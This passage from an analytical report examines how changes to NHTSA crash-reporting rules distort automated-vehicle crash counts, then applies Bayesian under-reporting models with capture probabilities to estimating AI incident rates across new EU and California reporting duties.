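|---|---|---|
| July–December 2021 | 38 | 6 |
| 2022 | 112 | 9 |
| 2023 | 224 | 19 |
| 2024 | 362 | 30 |
| January 2025–August 2026 | 1,622 | 81 |

The last row is from Jang and the others are from Teoh and colleagues. Jang keeps more of the doubtful cases and counts 828 crashes up to the end of 2024, compared with 736 for Teoh and colleagues. After adjusting for this difference, the monthly average after 2024 was about 2.4 times the average for 2024, even though the narrower rule applied for most of the later period.

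NHTSA's paperwork estimate is a poor substitute for these counts. It puts automated-driving crashes at 5,425 a year, more than the 3,773 filings in Jang's files from five years of reporting. The agency's totals for all filings, 8,245 in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) and 9,574 in 2026, are also poor measures of crashes. They include updates, and the earlier rules required companies to file even when they had nothing to report.

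Duplicates were common under the old rules. Auto Innovators (2021), a trade group for carmakers, pointed out that one crash could lead to four reports, from the carmaker and the suppliers of its camera, radar and processors. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both reported Cruise's crashes, and Waymo and its test-driver contractor, Transdev, both reported some of the same crashes. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents, an average of 1.7 records per incident, before excluding events outside their scope.

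NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that duplicates had added little to investigations and sometimes caused confusion, so the agency dropped most of them. The effect is visible in the totals: if both analyses began with the same files, subtracting the 1,692 earlier records from Jang's 3,773 leaves about 2,081 for the period after 2024.

| | July 2021–December 2024 | January 2025–August 2026 | Growth in monthly average |
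|---|---|---|---|
| Filings | 1,692 | about 2,081 | 2.6-fold |
| Distinct crashes (Jang) | 828 | 1,622 | 4.1-fold |
| Filings per crash | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.63 times |

Counting filings would therefore miss more than a third of the growth factor. Duplicates don't account for all of the fall from 2.0 to 1.3, because the filings also include updates and events that Jang later excluded.

### Recounting under a common definition

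Besides merging duplicates, an analyst has to account for the crashes that companies no longer have to report. One way is to drop the earlier crashes that the narrower rule would exclude and compare the rest with the later records. Applying the old rule to the later records doesn't work, because those records omit the crashes that the new rule excludes.

Suppose an operator doubles its mileage between the year before the change and the year after.

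| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 10 million | 20 million |
| Reports | 200 | 88 |
| Distinct crashes | 125 | 80 |
| Crashes that meet the new rule | 50 | 80 |
| Those crashes per million miles | 5 | 4 |

Reports fall by 56%, but crashes that meet the new rule rise by 60%, and the crash rate per mile falls by 20%. The four changes multiply:

**88 ÷ 200 = 2 (mileage) × 0.8 (crash rate) × 0.4 (narrower rule) × 0.69 (fewer duplicates) = 0.44**

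Only 50 of the 125 earlier crashes still qualify under the narrower rule, which multiplies the number of reports by 0.4. Fewer duplicates reduce the reports per crash from 1.6 to 1.1, which multiplies the total by a further 0.69.

These effects are better given as factors than as numbers of reports, because the number each step removes depends on the order of the steps. Merging duplicates in the earlier year removes 75 reports if the analyst does it first, but only 30 if the analyst first drops the crashes that no longer qualify, assuming 1.6 reports per crash. The factors are the same in either order when duplicates are spread evenly. If minor crashes had more duplicates than serious ones, the analyst would need to count duplicates separately for each group.

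### The recount on public data

Nobody can apply the June 2025 rule exactly to the older automated-driving records, because the old form did not record whether the damage exceeded $1,000. Jang instead uses several simpler definitions, which differ from the legal rule but are applied in the same way to the older and newer records.

| Crashes counted | July 2021–December 2024 | January 2025–August 2026 | Growth in monthly average |
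|---|---|---|---|
| All in scope | 828 | 1,622 | 4.1-fold |
| Injury, airbag or any tow | 243 | 809 | 7.0-fold |
| Injury, airbag or tow of the other vehicle | 119 | 265 | 4.7-fold |
| Injury or airbag | 103 | 216 | 4.4-fold |
| Probably serious enough to report to the police | 230 | 245 | 2.2-fold |

The growth factor ranges from 2.2 to 7.0 depending on the common definition, so the choice of definition probably matters more here than the change in the law did.

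The sevenfold rise is the least believable. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Damage alone is unlikely to explain this difference, since the automated vehicle is usually standing still when the other vehicle hits it. Robotaxi companies send a tow truck whenever a car can't resume driving by itself, even after a light knock to a sensor. As their fleets expand, tow-aways can become more common without crashes becoming more severe.

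For the last row, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used the company's description of each crash to classify whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. These descriptions often leave out important facts. In 18% of crashes where the form recorded an airbag deployment, the description did not mention it and the model classified the crash as not worth reporting. If companies have begun to write shorter descriptions, this method will undercount recent crashes.

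Injuries and airbag deployments are therefore the most reliable basis for comparison, although the number of injuries depends on how many people are in the cars. About half of the driverless vehicles in Jang's crashes were empty. If more driverless vehicles now carry passengers, similar crashes will injure more people.

Companies had to report these serious crashes under both versions of the rule, so their share of all reported crashes is a rough test of how much the new version excluded. That share was 12.4% up to 2024 and 13.3% afterwards. If the new rule had removed half of the less serious crashes, the share should have risen to about 22%. The rule may have excluded fewer crashes than its wording suggests, because robotaxis carry expensive sensors in exposed places and a minor bump could easily cost more than $1,000. The rule may also have excluded many minor crashes while those that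 remained reportable became less severe, which would have kept the share of serious crashes low.

### When the fields are missing

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* places vehicle crash filings in its top tier of evidence, which analysts can use to measure harm directly. Mengesha and colleagues are right that these filings are far better than news stories, but analysts who recount old crashes under a new reporting rule also need the facts that determine whether each crash would still qualify.

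Whether a driver-assistance crash must be reported often depends on whether a vehicle needed towing, but the Associated Press found the towing column mostly blank. NHTSA gave a figure of 8% without making clear how it treated crashes with no towing information.

An analyst can still calculate upper and lower limits. Suppose there were 1,000 crashes in the earlier year. In 600 of them, the form records something that still qualifies under the new rule, such as an airbag deployment. Another 80 qualified only because of a tow, and the remaining 320 forms have too many blanks to classify. Between 600 and 920 of the earlier crashes would therefore qualify under the new rule. If the later year has 800 crashes, the change in the comparable count could be anywhere from a 13% fall to a 33% rise. Leaving out the 320 would give a single number, but only by assuming that none of them qualified.

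Crash reports for automated vehicles don't record the cost of the damage. Teoh and colleagues complain that phrases such as "sustained minor damage" can mean many things, that nearly all the descriptions contain redactions, and that companies blacked out some entirely. In 68 of their 736 crashes, the automated vehicle hit something, so those would still count whatever the damage cost. Whether many of the others would count depends on the repair bill. Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of the crashes too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police, but that is a stricter test than $1,000 of damage, so it can't be used as a substitute.

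A field on the old form listing every criterion a crash met would have solved most of this problem. NHTSA now plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which could change the threshold again. When commenters questioned the 30-second window, NHTSA kept it partly because a large change might make trends difficult to compare with those from earlier versions of the order.

### Setting the count against mileage

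Waymo is the only large robotaxi operator that publishes detailed mileage, which grew faster than the crash counts. Its cars had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2024 and reached 200 million in February 2026, so its average monthly mileage was about nine times as high in the later period. Crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment rose 4.4-fold across all companies. This suggests that the rate per mile fell, though other companies' mileage is unknown.

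Limiting the comparison to Waymo avoids that problem. Teoh and colleagues' data include 372 crashes involving Waymo vehicles without a human driver up to 2024, or about 7.4 per million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 Waymo crashes in four cities from June 2025 to April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million.

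The reported rate fell by a quarter. If the new rule excluded a quarter of the crashes that companies previously had to report, the underlying rate did not change. If it excluded only a tenth, the rate fell by about 16%. The later rate may also be too high, because its crash count may include crashes with a safety driver on board, while its mileage covers only trips without one. So Waymo's cars may well have become safer per mile after 2024, but these two numbers are not enough to establish it.

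### California as a control

California's collision reports from companies testing self-driving cars could serve as a control series if the state's rule stayed the same. Since 2014 that rule has covered crashes with any injury or any amount of property damage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. That description, which accompanied the 2026 study, does not indicate that the threshold changed in June 2025. But a change in the form, or in which trips count as testing, could affect the series even if the threshold stayed the same. An analyst should compare the full text of the state rule before and after June 2025 before relying on the series.

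Suppose the rule stays the same, and state reports rise from 200 to 300 while federal reports of crashes in California fall from 200 to 180. The state count is multiplied by 1.5 and the federal count by 0.9, so the federal rule captures 0.9 / 1.5, or 60%, of the share of crashes it captured before.

The same crash can appear in both collections, so an analyst could also match crashes between them. A crash in the state's file but not in the federal one is either below the new federal threshold or missing because the company failed to report it. Reading the state reports on those crashes would show which, and would give a much better estimate of the share the threshold excludes than comparing totals can. Two-thirds of the crashes Teoh and colleagues studied happened in San Francisco or Los Angeles, so the overlap should be large.

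Matching crashes is difficult because the public federal files give only the month of the crash and withhold the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number. A large fleet in San Francisco can easily have several similar minor crashes in a month. The control also depends on how companies operate. If the state requires reports only during testing, crashes could disappear from its file when a company moves its cars into commercial service.

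California's reports cover self-driving test vehicles, so they can't serve as a control for driver assistance. They may also stop being a useful control for automated driving, because NHTSA encourages states to align their reporting rules with the federal ones. If California adopted the $1,000 threshold, the state and federal counts would have the same break.

### Why careful companies can look dangerous

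A company has to report a crash once it has *notice*, which means information from any source, verified or not. Companies differ widely in how much they learn about crashes. Automated vehicles usually have many sensors and send detailed data to their operator. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and some carmakers hear about a crash only if the owner contacts them and mentions that the system was on.

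Suppose two carmakers each have 1,000 qualifying crashes a year. The first maker's cars send an alert whenever an airbag deploys, so it learns of 900 crashes. The second relies on complaints and learns of 150. The first appears six times as dangerous, although both have the same number of crashes. If the second maker adds the same technology, its reports will rise sixfold with no change in safety, probably gradually as new models replace old ones. Better telemetry (data sent automatically from the car) could explain some of the growth in driver-assistance reports since 2025, but NHTSA publishes no breakdown that would show how much.

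The order does little to correct this. After its first report, a company must pass on new information it receives, but NHTSA does not require it to seek out more. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticised the new version of the order for not meaningfully addressing under-reporting. NHTSA says it checks police reports, news stories and complaints for unreported crashes. These checks should catch the worst cases but are unlikely to find every crash in which an airbag deployed.

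Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. In 2026, some commenters asked for mileage reporting, but NHTSA declined because it uses the order to get early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes watching for incidents from comparing the safety of different systems.

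Tesla's robotaxis show why incident counts can mislead when used to rank companies. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* says Tesla had reported 18 automated-driving incidents since starting the service in Austin, and attributes the lack of recent crashes to a small and shrinking fleet. Waymo had reported 648 in four cities over a similar period. At Waymo's rate of 5.6 per million miles, a company would have 18 crashes after about 3.2 million miles. If Tesla's robotaxis drove less than that, their reported crash rate was higher than Waymo's, even though Waymo's count was 36 times as high.

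## Estimating AI incident rates across the start of a duty

Suppose an insurer wants to know how often a certain kind of AI system causes serious harm. A regulator received two reports of such harm in the two years before a reporting duty began, and six in the year after. With only eight reports, the insurer needs to use them all, but companies had much less reason to report before the duty began.

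Eight reports over three years is 2.7 a year, while the latest year alone had 6. Both are rates of reports, but the insurer needs a rate of incidents. A well-established model for under-reported counts can combine the periods before and after the duty began, provided the analyst supplies a capture probability (the chance that an incident is reported) for each.

### Poisson counts and gamma priors

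The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count when incidents happen independently at a steady average rate. At an average of four incidents a year, about 20% of years have exactly four and about 2% have none.

An analyst has to infer the incident rate from the count of reports. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst starts with a *prior*, which is a probability distribution over the possible rates, chosen before seeing the reports. The analyst then uses the reports to shift probability towards the rates that make them likely, and the resulting distribution is the *posterior*.

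The usual prior for a Poisson rate is a *gamma distribution*, a family of curves over positive numbers. Two settings, called the shape and the rate, determine the curve, though this "rate" is not the rate of incidents. The average is the shape divided by the rate. With a shape of 2 and a rate of 0.5, the average is four incidents a year, and 95% of the probability lies between about 0.5 and 11. That prior would suit someone who expects a few incidents a year but wouldn't be very surprised by ten.

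To update a gamma prior, the analyst adds the number of incidents to the shape parameter and the years of observation to the rate parameter. Six incidents in one fully observed year would turn a shape of 2 and a rate of 0.5 into 8 and 1.5, giving an average of 5.3 incidents a year. This prior therefore has the same weight as half a year of observation with two incidents.

### Adding a capture probability for each period

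If each incident has the same independent chance of reaching the count, the reports also follow a Poisson distribution, with a lower average. A year with a capture probability of 0.2 then contains as much information as a fifth of a fully observed year. So the analyst adds up observed time instead of calendar time:

**posterior mean = (prior shape + all reports) ÷ (prior rate + years before × capture before + years after × capture after)**

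The table applies this to the insurer's eight reports, using two different guesses about capture.

| | Capture 0.2, then 0.6 | Capture 0.3, then 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Capture ratio | 3 | 3 |
| Fully observed years | 2 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.0 | 2 × 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.5 |
| Incidents a year, from reports alone | 8 ÷ 1.0 = 8 | 8 ÷ 1.5 = 5.3 |
| Posterior mean with the gamma prior | 10 ÷ 1.5 = 6.7 | 10 ÷ 2.0 = 5.0 |
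| 95% interval with the gamma prior | 3.2 to 11.4 | 2.4 to 8.5 |

The prior pulls both estimates towards its average of four. The pull is stronger in the first column because that estimate uses one year of data rather than one and a half. The naive figure of 2.7 a year is too low in both columns. The other naive figure, 6, falls between the two posterior means only by coincidence. If companies had reported 10% of incidents before the duty began and only 30% after, the reports alone would give an estimate of 16 a year.

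The calculation assumes that the true rate and the amount of use stayed the same for all three years. A known change in use is easy to include. If people used the system twice as much in the last year, that year counts double, and the observed time becomes 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.6, or 1.6. The estimate is then five incidents a year at the old level of use and ten at the new one.

It also assumes that every report describes a real incident. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which deals with reports of harm from individuals, explains that to infer a true rate, an analyst has to estimate or assume both how often people report harms that happened and how often they report harms that didn't. If one of the six later reports turns out not to describe a real incident, the first column's estimate falls from 8 to 7.

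### The ratio fixes the change but not the level

Both columns have a capture ratio of 3 and fit the reports equally well, yet they give different incident rates. Eight incidents a year, with capture of 0.2 before the duty and 0.6 after it, should produce 3.2 reports before and 4.8 after. A rate of 5.3 incidents a year, with capture of 0.3 and 0.9, should produce the same counts. No test on the reports can therefore distinguish the two, and even a perfect estimate of the capture ratio, from an interrupted time series or a control series, would not determine the incident rate.

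The ratio sets a minimum for the estimated incident rate but no maximum. Companies can't report more than 100% of incidents after the duty starts, so they can't have reported more than a third before it, and the estimate from reports alone can't be below 4.8 a year. If they reported 6% of incidents after the duty started and 2% before, the same eight reports would imply 80 a year.

Estimating the change in the true rate requires only the ratio of the capture rates in the two periods. When each period is estimated separately, the rate doubles in both columns, from 5 to 10 incidents a year in the first and from 3.3 to 6.7 in the second. Reports rose sixfold, from one a year to six, and better capture explains a factor of three. Chance could easily explain the remaining factor of two. If the true rate had not changed, at least six of the eight reports would fall in the last year about 32% of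 the time. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of nearly two-thirds to a twentyfold rise.

The capture ratio and a longer run of reports are enough for a regulator to judge whether a technology is becoming more dangerous, but not for an insurer to set a premium or for anyone to compare an AI system with the human work it replaces.

### Finding the level from outside

Crime counts have the same problem. US colleges must publish the number of sexual assaults that students report to campus authorities, and the total at 1,973 colleges rose by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018. In *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, Bradshaw and Blei (2024) analysed those figures with a Poisson model like the one above. They took their priors from a national survey that covers crimes people never reported to the police.

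The estimated share of assaults that students reported rose from 17.3% to 24.2%, while the estimated true rate stayed between 2.6 and 2.8 per 1,000 people a year. Better reporting therefore probably explains most of the rise in reported assaults. But the estimated true rate depends on a survey, and some victims may not tell an interviewer about an assault either. If so, the true rate is higher than the estimate, though comparisons between types of college are less affected.

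In simulations by Bradshaw and Blei, extra reports reduced the uncertainty about the rate and the reporting probability separately only down to a limit.

The estimates for individual colleges show why companies with similar numbers of reported incidents may have had very different numbers of actual incidents. In 2019, Randolph College had four reports of assault and the University of South Carolina's Columbia campus had five. The estimated reporting rates were 53% and 14%, which implies about eight assaults at Randolph and about 36 at the Columbia campus.

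Tuberculosis in Brazil is an easier case because an outside estimate of the share of cases reported already existed. Stoner and colleagues used the World Health Organization's figures to set a prior centred on about 88%. They widened its 95% range from roughly 77–94% to roughly 70–96% because their simulations showed that a confident prior centred on the wrong value gives misleading intervals. They also found that having complete counts for a few areas reduced the error more than using a more confident prior.

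Some researchers try to infer capture without outside information, using patterns in the series such as how closely one month resembles the next. *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) shows that steady under-reporting of a process in which each month depends only on the last can look identical to complete reporting of a process with a longer memory. The estimated capture probability therefore depends on which process the analyst assumed. Slater (2025), in *Modelling Under-Reported Data*, adds that models of this kind lose their usual interpretation when analysts apply them directly to under-reported counts.

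### When capture is a matter of expert opinion

No survey or inventory yet measures how many AI incidents reach a regulator, so an analyst would have to ask experts for estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one procedure for this, in which experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity, discuss their answers, and may then revise them. The paper uses it to estimate how much language models help people cause harm, but it could also be used to estimate capture probabilities.

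The analyst then turns each answer into a *beta distribution*, which describes uncertainty about a probability as the gamma does for a rate. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), on the effectiveness of security controls, does this for eight experts and mixes the resulting curves, which keeps their disagreement visible. Averaging their answers first would hide it and also bias the result. Suppose one expert puts capture after the duty at 0.3 and another at 0.9, with a capture ratio of 3. Using the average, 0.6, gives eight incidents a year, but using each answer separately gives 16 and 5.3, which average 10.7.

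The model uses these opinions as a further prior. Suppose experts give equal weight to capture probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 after the duty starts, and agree on a ratio of 3. The table shows how the insurer's eight reports change those weights under two gamma priors, both with a shape of 2.

| Capture after the duty | Experts' weight | Weight after the reports, if the gamma prior averages 4 | Weight after the reports, if it averages 20 |
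|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33% | 8% | 51% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 37% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 54% | 18% |
| Posterior mean, incidents a year | | 6.0 | 12.4 |

The reports contain no information about the level of capture, although they appear to show that it is probably high in the third column and probably low in the fourth. An analyst who expects few incidents will attribute eight reports to good reporting, while one who expects many will attribute them to bad reporting and arrive at an estimate twice as high.

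Using a flat prior to express complete ignorance of the reporting probability makes the estimate worse. Bradshaw and Blei cite an earlier result that this prior, combined with a standard vague prior on the rate, gives an infinite posterior mean. The flat prior allows reporting probabilities very close to zero, which imply an enormous number of incidents.

A published estimate should therefore come with a table of results under several capture probabilities and at least two priors. An analyst who distrusts priors can report upper and lower limits instead. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends such limits for AI harm rates, and they widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. If experts agree only that the capture probability after the duty starts is between 0.4 and 1, and that the ratio is 3, the reports alone give 4.8 to 12 incidents a year, before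 allowing for chance. Mengesha and colleagues propose giving no estimate if the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest.

### Attempts with AI incidents

Researchers have started to apply such models to AI, but no published study seems to have estimated an incident rate across the start of an AI reporting duty.

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, by Lambros and Wilson, is the closest study in method. OWASP, a software-security organisation, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, which practitioners rank by vote. Lambros and Wilson, who help lead that project, compared the vote with 6,639 incidents from public databases. Language models had sorted the incidents into 20 categories, often wrongly. Only 13% of the incidents in the worst category belonged there. Lambros and Wilson used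 a statistical model to correct each category's count for incidents that were wrongly included or missed.

For harms that journalists had described, the researchers could not measure the share of incidents the sorting missed in 16 of the 20 categories. Instead, they used a beta prior for the share it found, with a mean of about 1%. Ninety per cent of that prior lies between 0.05% and 2.9%, so under the prior alone a single correctly sorted incident could represent anywhere from 34 to nearly 2,000 incidents. After the correction, some categories had ten or more possible ranks. The correction covers only incidents already in the databases, not those that nobody made public.

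Mengesha and colleagues mostly avoided incident reports in their estimate for chatbots and self-harm. They started from OpenAI's figures on how many users show signs of suicidal planning and how often its models respond badly, then extended these to other chatbots and to the whole United States. By this estimate, relevant conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number with bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to about 33%.

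With errors of up to a factor of two allowed in the harm figures and 1.5 in the use figures, the estimated probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell was 59%. Another 32% went to "unclassifiable". The approach depends on a company being willing to publish, and it assumes that rivals' chatbots behave similarly. But it gives an estimate of the level of harm, which the incident databases could not.

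Other projects decline to estimate a rate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes and do not estimate how common the failures are. Its largest block of records comes from a single research site. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that, in news-based records, the loss of routine incidents probably outweighs the extra reports that public attention brings. If so, the share of incidents captured falls over the years before a duty begins, and an estimate of that share from several years earlier would be too high.

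### When nobody reported anything before

Many AI incident series will begin with zeros, and what those zeros mean depends almost entirely on the share of incidents that get reported. The table gives the highest true incident rate compatible with no reports in two years. Any higher rate would produce no reports less than 5% of the time.

| Capture probability | Fully observed years | Highest compatible rate |
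|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 incidents a year |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 7.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 75 |
| 0 | 0 | No limit |

The last row describes a regulator with no way to receive reports, as was the case for most AI authorities until recently. The calculation leaves out such a period, so six reports in the following year, with capture of 0.6, give an estimate of ten incidents a year. If reporting was possible and capture was 0.2, two years without reports are evidence of a lower rate and reduce the estimate to six. A steady rate of six incidents a year would still produce no reports in the first two years about 9% of the time, so a change from zero reports to six does not show that incidents began with the duty. The change also cannot be used to calculate a capture ratio, because that would require dividing by zero.

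News-based records also show zero incidents for periods when incidents did occur. Abraham and colleagues classified 46 months as showing no evidence of automated-vehicle incidents when they used the AI Incident Database, but no months when they used California's compulsory reports. News-based records can also miss incidents in particular regions. According to the AI Incident Database's *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, African countries account for only about 4.2% of the database's records and 1.3% of those in the OECD's monitor. The paper attributes these low shares to harms that never become public.

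### What to record before and after the start date

The three unknowns in the model are the share of incidents captured before the duty, the share captured after it, and the amount of AI use. Companies and regulators could measure all three, or at least narrow the range of estimates, if they started before the duty took effect.

To get a baseline, a company can search its complaints and logs from the year before the duty for events that the coming law would cover. It can estimate the total from a random sample. If it checks 2,000 of 100,000 complaints and finds four qualifying incidents, the estimate for the year is 200, with a 95% interval from about 55 to 510. The company should also keep the facts that decide each case, such as whether anyone went to hospital, because the definition may change, as the US threshold for crash reports did.

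The same kind of search after the start date measures capture directly. If auditors find ten qualifying incidents, of which the company had reported six, a flat prior on capture gives a beta posterior with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.83. If the company had reported 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 0.50–0.69. Auditors can find only incidents that left a trace, so these estimates are still somewhat too high.

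If a voluntary scheme continues unchanged for a year alongside the compulsory one, both draw on the same incidents, so their counts can be compared without assuming that the true rate stayed constant. For example, if the voluntary scheme receives 5 reports and the compulsory one receives 15, the capture ratio is 3.

The overlap can also give an estimate of the total number of incidents, including unreported ones. Suppose the old channel receives reports of 20 incidents, the new one receives 30, and 12 appear in both. The old channel received 12 of the new channel's 30, or 40%. If it received 40% of all incidents, there were 50. This method, known as *capture–recapture*, requires the two channels to be independent. If serious incidents tend to reach both, or a news story prompts a formal report, the estimate will be too low.

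A stricter reporting channel also does not necessarily catch more incidents. *A Bayesian Spatiotemporal Model to Estimate Disease Burden Using Hospital-Based Active Surveillance* (2026) compared two systems that track leptospirosis, a bacterial disease, in Puerto Rico. It estimated that the passive system captured about 22% of cases and the active one about 14%, although the uncertainty intervals overlap.

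Every report should give the dates of the incident, its discovery and the report. Abraham and colleagues found that automated vehicle incidents took an average of 170 days to enter the news-based record, so a year's count stays incomplete well into the next year. The discovery date lets analysts distinguish slow detection from slow reporting.

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that a lack of data on how much AI systems are used threatens to undermine the new reporting duties from the start. The right measure of exposure depends on the harm. It could be the number of applicants that recruitment software screens, or the hours that an agent with internet access works unsupervised.

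A regulator should publish how many companies the reporting duty covers, how many reported something and how many confirmed that they had nothing to report. Otherwise, a rise from 6 reports to 12 could mean twice as many incidents or one more company complying. US rules once required such confirmations from medical-device makers and automated-vehicle companies, but no longer do.

### Europe in 2027 and 2028

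The EU can still collect a baseline. The year before the duty takes effect runs from December 2026 to November 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to July 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission could invite a sample of providers to search their records for those periods and submit the results without names. It should publish the two groups separately, because a combined total would have two breaks eight months apart. For those eight months, the product systems could also serve as a control for the stand-alone ones.

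Providers could start a baseline with the definitions in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). Under the draft, an injury is serious if it requires hospital treatment, and property damage is serious only if it exceeds 5% of the purchase price. A violation of fundamental rights must affect people on a large scale, as when a recruitment system excludes candidates by gender. The baseline also needs a counting rule for such cases, since one biased system that rejects 5,000 people could count as one incident or 5,000. Providers should note whether each system would fall under the Act, because the Act will exempt most older systems.

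Cost is a reasonable objection, particularly for small providers, and the Commission wants to keep out reports that call for no action from the authorities. Having a sample of providers each check a sample of records would largely address these concerns, and the results need not go through the channel for urgent reports. Liability is a harder problem, because a company that looks for past harms may create evidence against itself. An independent auditor who passes on only totals would reduce that risk without removing it, so some companies would still refuse. Those that agreed would probably be better run, and their capture probability would overestimate that of the rest.

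### California's yearly summaries

California's reporting duty began in January 2026, so it is too late to start a new baseline there, but developers can still search their 2025 logs if they kept them. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page lists a summary due every 1 January from 2027 to 2038, so the series will grow by one number a year.

Developers must already give the date of the incident. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, doesn't list a discovery date among the required items, but the office could ask for one. It could also publish the number of developers covered. That number may change, because another state department must start reviewing the definition of a frontier developer every year, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

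Confidentiality limits what California can publish about use. With so few developers, even a total can reveal a company's usage. If only two companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. An index that sets the first year at 100 would be safer and would still show whether incidents had grown faster than use. Cal OES could also collect the figures privately and publish only a range for the incident rate. Large developers already send it confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, so a secure route for such figures exists.

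Confidentiality is a much weaker argument against publishing dates by quarter or the number of companies covered, and publishing them would take little effort. Together they would show whether a change in the count came from late reports or from new reporters. Estimating the capture probability would still require an audit. Suppose the first summary lists no incidents for 2026. That is compatible with up to six incidents a year if developers detect and report half of those that meet the state's definition, and with up to 30 if they detect and report a tenth.
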